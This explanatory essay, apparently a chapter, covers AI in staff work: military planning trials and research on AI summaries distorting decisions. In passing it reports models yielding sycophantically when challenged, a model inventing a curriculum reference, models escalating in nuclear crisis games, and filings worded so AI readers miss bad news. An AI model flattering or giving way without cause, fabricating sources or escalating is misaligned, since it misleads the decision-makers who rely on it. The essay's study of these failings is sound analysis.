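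AI drafting can make a clear memo weaker evidence that its author understands the subject. Suppose that 60 of 100 section heads understand their subject. Without a model, 54 of those 60 write a clear memo, and so do 12 of the other 40. A director who receives a clear memo can then be 82% confident that its author understands the subject (54 out of 66). If everyone uses a model and all 100 memos are clear, that figure drops to 60%, the same as if the director had read nothing.

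The evidence that this happens comes mainly from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. Before language models, employers there were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. When the researchers simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

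Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that models improved the letters of weaker applicants most. This did not bring more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that influenced recruiters less.

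In an interview about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill said that AI makes everyone look alike under some conditions and reveals skill more clearly under others. It could reveal skill in a ministry if the officials who understand a subject best also give a model the best instructions and catch most of its mistakes.

Hiring also differs from staff work because a job applicant is usually a stranger to the employer. The director may have worked with the section head for years, and can ask why heavy traffic matters and soon tell from the answer whether the section head has understood the report. A minister who has never met the engineer or the section head is closer to the employer's position, and relies on the director to have asked that question.

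Small signs of human effort are unreliable because people can fake them. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes a worker who edited AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues and added a grammatical error so they would not look too perfect.

There is little evidence on whether people understand a subject less when a model writes about it for them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reviews this evidence and treats it as exploratory. Kosmyna and colleagues compared only 18 people and found that those who had written essays unaided before using a model remembered their text better than those who had started with the model. Better recall also does not necessarily mean that they understood the subject better.

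The argument that something is lost rests on more than memory. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that an author can understand a model's sentence and use it competently without developing the further ideas that working it out might have produced. For example, a section head could keep the model's phrase "if heavy traffic continues" and defend it to the director. Someone who had studied the engineer's measurements until they understood the role of traffic might also have thought of banning lorries.

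If so, it should matter when people start using the model. The same review describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) in which people solved creative problems. Those who used ChatGPT freely did better while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they later worked alone. The people who did best on the later task had come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. A section head could do the same by reading the forty pages and noting possible options before opening Copilot, although that would use up some of the 78 minutes.

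## What happened when military staffs planned with language models?

Armed forces follow a set procedure to prepare options for a commander, so researchers can test a model on one step and compare its output with that of people doing the same work.

The procedure starts with mission analysis, in which the staff works out what its orders require and imply. An order to hold a river crossing from Thursday, for example, implies keeping open the road that supplies it. The staff then develops courses of action, the military's term for options, and tests each against what the enemy might do. Finally, it compares them and recommends one to the commander. According to Chapa and Cantu's *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics and other branches usually does this work. These officers have much the same power over the commander's choice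 as the director had over the minister's in the bridge example.

Researchers have tried or proposed models for most of these steps. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model reads the order from higher command and lists its stated and implied tasks. The paper says mission analysis needs the most precision of any step, because mistakes there make flawed courses of action much more likely. For example, if the model overlooks the supply road, every option may leave it undefended.

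### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three rounds of an experiment called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Programmers, most of them from companies, had a week or two to build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

The first round tested a narrow task, deciding what could be done about a particular object, from attacking it to rescuing it. Battle managers first worked unaided, then handled similar problems with the new tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that they decided seven times faster with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid answers, with errors comparable to people's. Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff. The assisted phase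 also came second, so practice may account for part of the gain.

In the second round, the tools matched weapons to targets. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were about 400 times as fast per option, but a general on the project told reporters that not all the options were viable. The errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

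Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools were about as accurate as people. This is less reassuring when the tools produce so many more options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In the same round, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and someone would need the expertise and time to find them.

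In the third round, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to produce complete courses of action for several problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

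This compares the best of several tools with the people as a group. The published figures include no scores for the other tools or for the best human team. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew who had produced it. It is also unclear how many of the tools used language models. Some probably did, because the organisers watched for hallucinations (they reported none), but ordinary optimisation software can also match aircraft to targets.

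Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had reworked the same material, including the spreadsheets, so that its software could use all of it. A human team might also have done better with a reorganised briefing pack.

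The general's example in the second round involved weather, but the simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

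Still, real emergencies are often unfamiliar and stressful. Software that can draw on all 20 pages at once would help a staff in the conditions where people did badly.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one experiment. One suggested what to do about a target, the next ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund compared the work to that of a "good staff officer" who packages options for a general.

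Linking tools also raises the chance of an error somewhere in the chain. If each of the three tools were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. The organisers were still analysing the data when Ohlund spoke to a reporter for DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for a later round. In that article, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to a general's real decisions, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans were valid.

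### Donovan at the Army War College

Army planners had less success with Donovan, a language-model system sold by Scale AI. In May 2025 the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, used it in a week-long classified wargame, a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. The players included staff from a theatre army, the headquarters responsible for army operations across a region.

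In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) describe three weaknesses in Donovan. When asked how long a unit would take to move, it would guess from its data instead of calculating. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables even worse. It also lost track of earlier work unless a user deliberately managed its memory.

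When the War College used Donovan again in July 2024, the system ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Poor arithmetic and short memory are no longer general limits of language models, because current models can write and run a short program to calculate movement times and can keep notes in files between sessions. How well a system handles geography depends more on the data it can access, since even an excellent model cannot plan a route well without current information on roads and bridges.

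But a staff can only use the system it has. The programme that paid for Donovan covered licences but not further development, so the faults the War College found went uncorrected. Staffs doing classified planning may also have to use models weaker than the best available, because they are not allowed to enter secret war plans into the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

A better model would not necessarily have changed how planners reacted to the AI tool Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame in a course for theatre army staff in July 2025. One team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed its use. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

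This is anchoring, the tendency of a first proposal to pull later thinking towards it. A confident colonel's first proposal can have the same effect, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not compare the team with one that started from a flawed human plan. They call their evidence anecdotal. They advise planners to think a problem through before consulting a model, and to stop using it when they no longer understand the plan themselves, since a person will have to brief the commander and take responsibility for the consequences.

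In another exercise that month, trainee Army strategists drew up a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and nothing in Donovan's output prompted them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that language models, because of how they are designed, cannot reason about situations without precedent. The example does not support so broad a claim, because people have written a great deal about Taiwan and US–China relations, and a large model's training data would have included many texts on the subject. The students also missed this familiar subject. The facilitator noticed the omission after seeing other students leave Taiwan out of their proposals once it had dropped out of the news.

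### Who used the tool, and when

Chapa and Cantu describe a longer trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the college's five planning exercises. The students answered surveys, and the vendor recorded how much they used the tool.

The military staffs used language models most during mission analysis, when a team is still collecting ideas, and less as they narrowed their options. Those who kept using the models in the later steps reported better answers. They may have learned to ask better questions by persisting, but they may also have been more skilled from the start or had problems that suited the models. The users judged the answers themselves, and no one compared the plans.

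Students were also much keener to use the model when they worked outside their own field, as when an artillery officer had to plan supplies or information operations. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant. This is a sensible way to use a reference tool, but people then rely on it most where they are least able to spot a subtle mistake. A real planning team can reduce that risk by having its logistics officer check what the artillery officer has learned from the model about supplies.

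Students also tended to settle questions by asking each other instead of the model. To counter this, Chapa and Cantu suggest writing standard prompts in advance and requiring teams to consult the model at set points, such as when they compare courses of action. A brief article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports more encouraging results from a November 2025 wargame at the Army's staff college, where AI helped participants get more work done and helped novice planners apply doctrine, the military's official guidance on how to operate.

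### Passing an examination

In early 2026 the Army War College gave four commercial models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) the oral examination that its students take after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) call the test MilBench in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*. Eight faculty members in three panels asked each model two or three of the standard questions and followed up as they saw fit. They graded the answers on strategic thinking, communication and how well they integrated course concepts.

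All four models passed every time without the course materials. Claude averaged an A, and the other three averaged a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. However, the examiners knew they were grading AI, and they were not always consistent. One gave grades in the A range but afterwards predicted below-average to failing grades.

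The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that don't show in the grades. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini's answers became repetitive and its voice garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, which may have been a fault of its voice mode. All the models tended to give way when challenged. When an examiner pointed out a planning error, Claude replied "Of course. You're right". A good officer should concede a real error, but the examiners also saw models yield when they could have defended a position. When allowed to pick a region to discuss, every model chose the Indo-Pacific, a small example of the convergence discussed in a later section.

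A pass is weaker evidence about a model than about an officer. An officer who reaches the War College has spent many years running units, dealing with other staffs and living with the results of decisions, while a model can explain deterrence theory without any of that experience. A clear memo is likewise weaker evidence of understanding when a model may have drafted it.

The tasks also differ. Examiners choose the questions and know enough to challenge a weak answer, whereas a staff officer has to work out which questions matter, perhaps by learning that a bridge on the supply route is closed, and then reconcile the intelligence branch's view with the logistics branch's. The reader of the finished paper may know too little to challenge it. Boyce and his co-authors say that the examination tests a grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences.

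*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, comes closer to staff work. It marks a model's brief against separate yes-or-no criteria, each tied to US joint doctrine, and gives special weight to critical omissions. It gives no credit for good prose, so a plan that left out the supply road could lose marks even if it impressed a reader.

### Models and 107 experts

The best-known comparison of language models with security experts is now mainly of historical interest. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 107 experts, in 21 teams, advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After learning that it had misfired and killed or injured Chinese crew members, they recommended a response. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same game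 and asked each to simulate whole teams.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. The models were more likely to escalate in the first stage but showed no clear pattern in the second. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The simulated discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", which would be a serious fault if a commander used them in place of a real staff meeting.

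Both models are long out of date, and the later studies use different games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is the closest to a repeat, because it gave several models the same briefings and choices that people had received in crisis simulations designed for training. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer models lead opposing states through nuclear crises. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and under pressure they reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

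Leading a state in a game is different from drafting options for someone else to judge. In the War College's cyber-attack exercise, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites an experiment in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed models' decisions. A staff can guard against this by asking the same question several times in different words and telling the commander if the recommendation changes.

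### Speed, scores and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, warns that fast planning tools may encourage officers to trust scores over judgement. Gallitelli's example is COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory. An officer describes the mission to its language model, which proposes a course of action within seconds and revises it if asked. The system then plays out the approved version in a simulation based on the video game StarCraft II.

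COA-GPT reports the losses on each side and a total score. A plan gains 10 points for each enemy unit it eliminates or piece of key terrain it takes, and loses 10 for each friendly unit that is destroyed or retreats. Two invented plans show how the score can mislead:

| | Frontal attack | Encirclement |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy units eliminated | 8 | 2 |
| Key terrain taken | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly units lost | 4 | 0 |
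| Total score | 40 | 30 |

The frontal attack scores higher, although it loses four units and fails to take the crossing. A commander who looked at all three rows above the total would probably choose the encirclement, but one given 300 plans ranked by score might never see it.

Gallitelli compares this with the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please superiors, and only 2% of American commanders later considered the count an effective measure. COA-GPT's scores also leave out civilian harm, morale and the political effects of an attack, and its simulation assumes that the position of every unit is known. If an intelligence officer thinks there are "probably two companies" in a wood, someone has to turn that into a definite number before the simulation can run, so the uncertainty is lost before the model proposes anything.

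One point in the model's favour is that a human staff in a hurry may give the commander very little to judge. Gallitelli accepts that a commander and staff can typically evaluate only two or three courses of action, whereas COA-GPT can generate dozens. The staff may include some of those two or three mainly to make its favourite look good, as in the bridge paper, leaving the commander one serious option. Even if the staff develops three options in earnest, it has a 53% chance of ending up with one workable option or none, assuming that 48% of human options are workable, as in the third Air Force round, and that each succeeds or fails independently.

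More options help only if somebody has time to compare them. A staff could use a model to find a fourth course of action they had overlooked, then use the time saved to test all four against an enemy who does something unexpected. Gallitelli also proposes that the system attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each plan, so that the commander can see where a high score was based on a guess. The captain in the 2026 experiment instead described using the saved time to complete four or five more tasks in the same hour. At that pace, the team has about ten minutes for each task, including the time needed to decide whether the tool is right.

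## What is lost when a model summarises a paper for someone senior?

A language model can summarise a document that nobody senior has opened. Checking that every sentence agrees with the source is not enough, because a summary can also mislead by leaving things out. In the bridge example, "the bearings may fail within five years" agrees with the engineer's report but doesn't mention the heavy traffic.

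Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, called information fidelity, in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. A summary has high fidelity if it leads its reader to the decision that the full source would have supported. The test compares the summary only with its source, so a summary can have perfect fidelity even if the source is wrong.

### How to measure a changed decision

Suppose that a minister could read both versions of the bridge paper afresh and, after each one, gave every option a probability of being the best choice. The numbers here are invented:

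| | Lorry ban | Replacement | Reinspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the forty pages (*S*) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| After the one-page summary (*C*) | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The minister's first choice has changed from the ban to replacement, which Lee and colleagues call a decision flip. Over *N* papers,

decision flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*,

where *f* is 1 for each paper whose summary changes the first choice and 0 for each of the others. If three papers in ten flip, the rate is 30%.

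Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far the probabilities move, even if the first choice stays the same:

TVD = ½ Σ |*C* − *S*|,

where the sum runs over the options. Here the gaps are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05. They add up to 0.50, and half of that is 0.25. The formula halves the total because any probability that one option loses goes to another, so the sum counts each movement twice.

The measures can give conflicting results. If a minister's confidence is 0.41 in the ban and 0.40 in replacement, a shift of 0.01 from the ban to replacement reverses the minister's preference. A minister whose confidence in the ban drops from 0.90 to 0.60 still prefers the ban, but the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.30, and the minister may now want more evidence before signing.

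A minister who has read the report will still remember it when reading the summary, so an office would need two similar readers or a simpler measure. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, measure the loss by counting questions. If the source answers *N* questions and the summary answers *k* of them, the loss is *N* − *k*. An office could list twelve questions about the bridge that the report answers and a minister might ask. If the summary answers nine of them, the loss is three. But the basic count gives a question about heavy traffic no more weight than one about the grade of steel.

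### Company filings and earnings calls

Lee and colleagues measured how faithful summaries were to 300 sections of quarterly filings, in which managers of large American companies discuss their results, and to transcripts of 297 earnings calls, where executives present results to investors and take questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shortened each text to 20 bullet points, or between 4% and 5% of its length. At that rate, the engineer's forty pages would become a little under two pages.

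The decision-makers were also models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. From the text alone, each estimated how likely the company's shares were to fall by more than 5% in the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or end up in between. Each model read every version three times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

| What the decision models read | Flips, filings | TVD, filings | Flips, calls | TVD, calls |
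|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| A summary that keeps context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

The top row shows how often the models changed their decision when they reread the same text. This noise might explain a quarter of the flips after a plain summary, but not the rest. With 40 bullets instead of 20, the probabilities moved less, but the models still flipped much more often than they did after rereading.

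The choice of summariser also mattered. With all four models tested, decisions flipped at least twice as often as they did on rereading. Some models pushed decisions about particular companies towards optimism and others towards pessimism. On average, two summarisers led to the same decision for only about 75% of the documents. An older study, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), found a more consistent slant in GPT-3.5, whose summaries exaggerated the tone of company documents, whether positive or negative. An office that changes its AI supplier may therefore also change the slant of its summaries, and readers who see only one version have no way to notice.

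### The missing caveats

To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each document into single facts and sort them into headlines, context and boilerplate. A rise in sales would be a headline, and the unusually large order that caused it would be context, because it changes how a reader should interpret the rise. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets and the summaries kept most of the context.

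A summary has to leave something out, and it is reasonable to prioritise headline facts, so the researchers checked whether the missing context had affected decisions. They took the summaries that had caused a flip, added the omitted context and had the decision models read them again. For filings, 37% of the flipped decisions returned to the original. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts reversed only 16–19%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the recovery. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19–27% with other facts. Missing context is thus one cause of the flips, but most of them persisted after the researchers restored it.

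The plain instruction had encouraged this loss by limiting each bullet to one fact and the list to the 20 most important facts. "The bearings may fail within five years" would be a good bullet by that standard, but "heavy traffic speeds up the wear" might not make the list.

### Two remedies

The simpler remedy is to give the summariser better instructions. Lee and colleagues told it to keep whatever gives a number its meaning, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, and to include caveats that would change the reader's interpretation. This cut flips on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. On earnings calls, where less context had been missing, flips fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

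Unlike the plain instruction, the new one also specified what decision the summary was for, which may explain some of the improvement. A minister's office could easily do the same by telling the model that the minister has to choose between a lorry ban, new bearings and another inspection.

In the second remedy, two different models each write a summary under the better instruction, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take several steps) checks them against the source. The agent finds points on which the summaries disagree and searches the source for the relevant passages. It makes at least four such checks, then picks the summary that overclaims less. It must leave that summary unchanged, because in early trials an agent that could edit tended to separate claims from their context again.

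On one of the calls, executives at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned of possible further losses on older programmes. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both the warning and the caveat that the opportunity could not yet be quantified. The agent chose the second summary. Gemini reached the same neutral decision from that summary as from the full transcript, but an optimistic one from the first.

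With this check, flips fell to 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on calls, which removed about half of the excess over rereading for filings and a quarter for calls. But the check was not significantly better than the improved instruction alone, so most offices should probably start with the instruction. An office might still want the check for important papers because it is cheap, at $9.07 for all the filings compared with $6.69 for plain summaries.

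The researchers, several of whom work for financial or AI companies, also tried the method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Forecasts based on the checked summaries had a correlation with actual returns 23.8% higher than forecasts based on plain summaries, and 8.3% higher than forecasts based on the full documents. So a decision that differs from the one the source supports is not always worse. Managers write these filings about their own companies, and a shorter text may leave out distracting material.

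According to Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. A section head who knew that the minister's office used a model to shorten papers could word an awkward finding the same way.

The study does not show how often an investor or a minister would change a decision after reading a summary, because small models made all the decisions in its main experiment. These models may react more or less strongly than a person to a missing detail. The 31.5% figure is a good reason to test summaries on their readers, but it doesn't show that a model would serve those readers worse than a junior analyst, because no human analysts wrote 20-bullet summaries for comparison.

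### What summaries do to human readers

Experiments show that AI summaries influence people's judgements, though most of the judgements tested had little to do with government. Alessa (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Summaries changed the tone of the original in 26.42% of cases across the models tested. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the extra purchases to summaries that made reviews sound more positive.

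That explanation may be incomplete. An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common change in tone in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, which ought to discourage buyers. The result may depend on which models and reviews the researchers used. A short, tidy text might also make a purchase seem simpler, whatever its tone.

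The earlier version also found that summaries favoured the beginning of a text. One of the most effective remedies was to split the source into thirds and give each third an equal share of the summary. Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on company documents, but it did little to improve decisions. Compared with a plain summary, the flip rate was almost the same on filings (30.1%) and worse on calls (29.8%). Covering a document evenly does not guarantee that a caveat stays attached to the claim it limits.

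People may not notice how much an AI summary influences them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products in different orders. Participants preferred the reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four public issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, including on which policies to support.

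*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment that comes closer to staff work. Researchers gave investors an AI summary of the annual report during companies' conference calls. Investors asked 46% more questions than on calls without a summary, and the additional questions tended to come from less experienced people. That is a benefit, just as it is when a summary helps a minister challenge the director. But the questions also followed the summary's topics more closely. If a summary of the bridge report leaves out traffic, the minister may ask more questions and still not ask about traffic.

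Ko, Gao and Leung (2026) found in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* that AI summaries of earnings calls made professional analysts more efficient but did not necessarily narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors.

All these experiments compare an AI summary with the original text or with no summary. A summary by an official might sway readers just as much.

Links to the source can help a reader who has time to follow them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a small trial in which physicians reviewed heart-failure patients' records using summaries whose key details linked to the original notes. They often finished faster and were no less accurate. The researchers had also told the model which questions a heart-failure summary must answer. An office could draw up a similar list for papers it often produces,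 such as spending requests.

### Findings that grow broader

Scientific advice is especially vulnerable to lost qualifications, because a study's result normally holds only for certain people, doses and periods. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary broadened the original by turning a finding about a specific group into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

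One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

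Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many of the summaries did, first after a simple request and then after one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

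Asking for accuracy made the summaries from three of these models less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Their result is consistent with the success of Lee and colleagues' improved instruction, which named the things to keep instead of asking for accuracy in general. In the experiments with relayed economic forecasts, reminding people exactly what to pass on also worked. An official who wants the trial's length and doses in the summary should probably ask for them.

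Another remedy was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical setting of 0.7. Most chatbot users cannot change this setting, but an office that builds its own tool can.

The study compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written of the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which means such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. For example, if 30 of 100 expert summaries contained one (odds of 30 to 70), about 68 of 100 model summaries would. The digest's writers are specialists writing for specialists, so a university press officer or a generalist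 section head might do worse than they did.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would rarely mislead anyone, such as writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the trial found that it "did not". Turning a finding into advice is more serious in staff work, because it makes part of the decision for the reader. *Sci2Pol*, the earlier test of science-based policy briefs, found that leading models often confused a study's implications with recommendations, and sometimes put recommendations in the section that should only describe the problem. A minister reading such a brief may think the model's advice came from the scientists.

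A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret sweeping claims without numbers, such as "parental warmth is protective". It suggests that models may overuse such claims because they rate them as more credible than people do.

### Two people with the same needs

A summary can also be unfair when officials are making decisions about individuals, for example on social care or visas. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took a London council's notes on 617 older people and made a second version of each person's notes, changing only their gender. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024, and two older models summarised both versions. If a model treats men and women alike, the two summaries should differ only in words such as "he" and "she".

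Llama 3 passed on every measure, but Gemma did not. Gemma described a man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman with identical notes as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but summarised the woman's as "health complications". It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It also began many more of the women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes…"), which left fewer words to describe the person.

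Gemma mostly left things out or made them vague. Rickman found only 18 invented illnesses in almost 30,000 summaries by the four models. A checker who compared one woman's summary with her notes might therefore find no false statement. The pattern appears only when somebody compares pairs of summaries whose source notes differ only in the person's sex. Offices can test their own tools the same way by changing a name, a sex or a home town and comparing the results.

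Rickman did not test whether social workers would have given women less care, and an assessment in person might correct a misleading summary. Rickman also did not compare the models' summaries with those by social workers, who may have biases of their own. The models were small versions that could run on the council's secure equipment, and they are now old. Still, a September 2026 article, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, cites the study as the clearest demonstration of such bias in models and sensibly concludes that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision.

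### What newer models still leave out

Newer models seem to invent and distort less. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research on microbes and cancer. Neither made a false or distorted statement in 75 answers, though smaller versions of both made a few. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The larger models still left things out, and did so more than the smaller ones. The models also tended to leave out the same things.

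Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, found a similar pattern in news summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The summaries hardly ever hid who had done what to whom. Two judges agreed that the model had distorted responsibility without good reason in only 0.4% of them. But the models often dropped important content, or stated as fact claims that the article had attributed to a source, such as the police. The same error in a bridge paper could turn "the contractor says the bearings are sound" into "the bearings are sound". The judges were models too, and they often disagreed about omissions. The summaries were about half as long as the articles, which gave the models far more room than a one-page brief would.

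Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of Rickman or of Peters and Chin-Yee with the most capable models of late 2026. In Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, newer models mostly broadened findings more than older ones did, so a recent release date is not good evidence that the problem has gone. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

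### How well do people summarise?

Medicine has the best comparisons, because doctors constantly summarise records for each other. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked 21 emergency physicians to compare pairs of one-sentence summaries of 99 cases, one by GPT-4o and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. The physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors' 3.40, and also rated GPT-4o's higher for completeness and usefulness. They preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, which is less decisive than the ratings.

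The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had written their summaries during real shifts, with the patient in front of them, but the judges saw only the written notes that the model had used. Anything a doctor had learned by talking to the patient might have looked like an error. The judges found that the doctors' summaries had more nuance but occasionally omitted key details.

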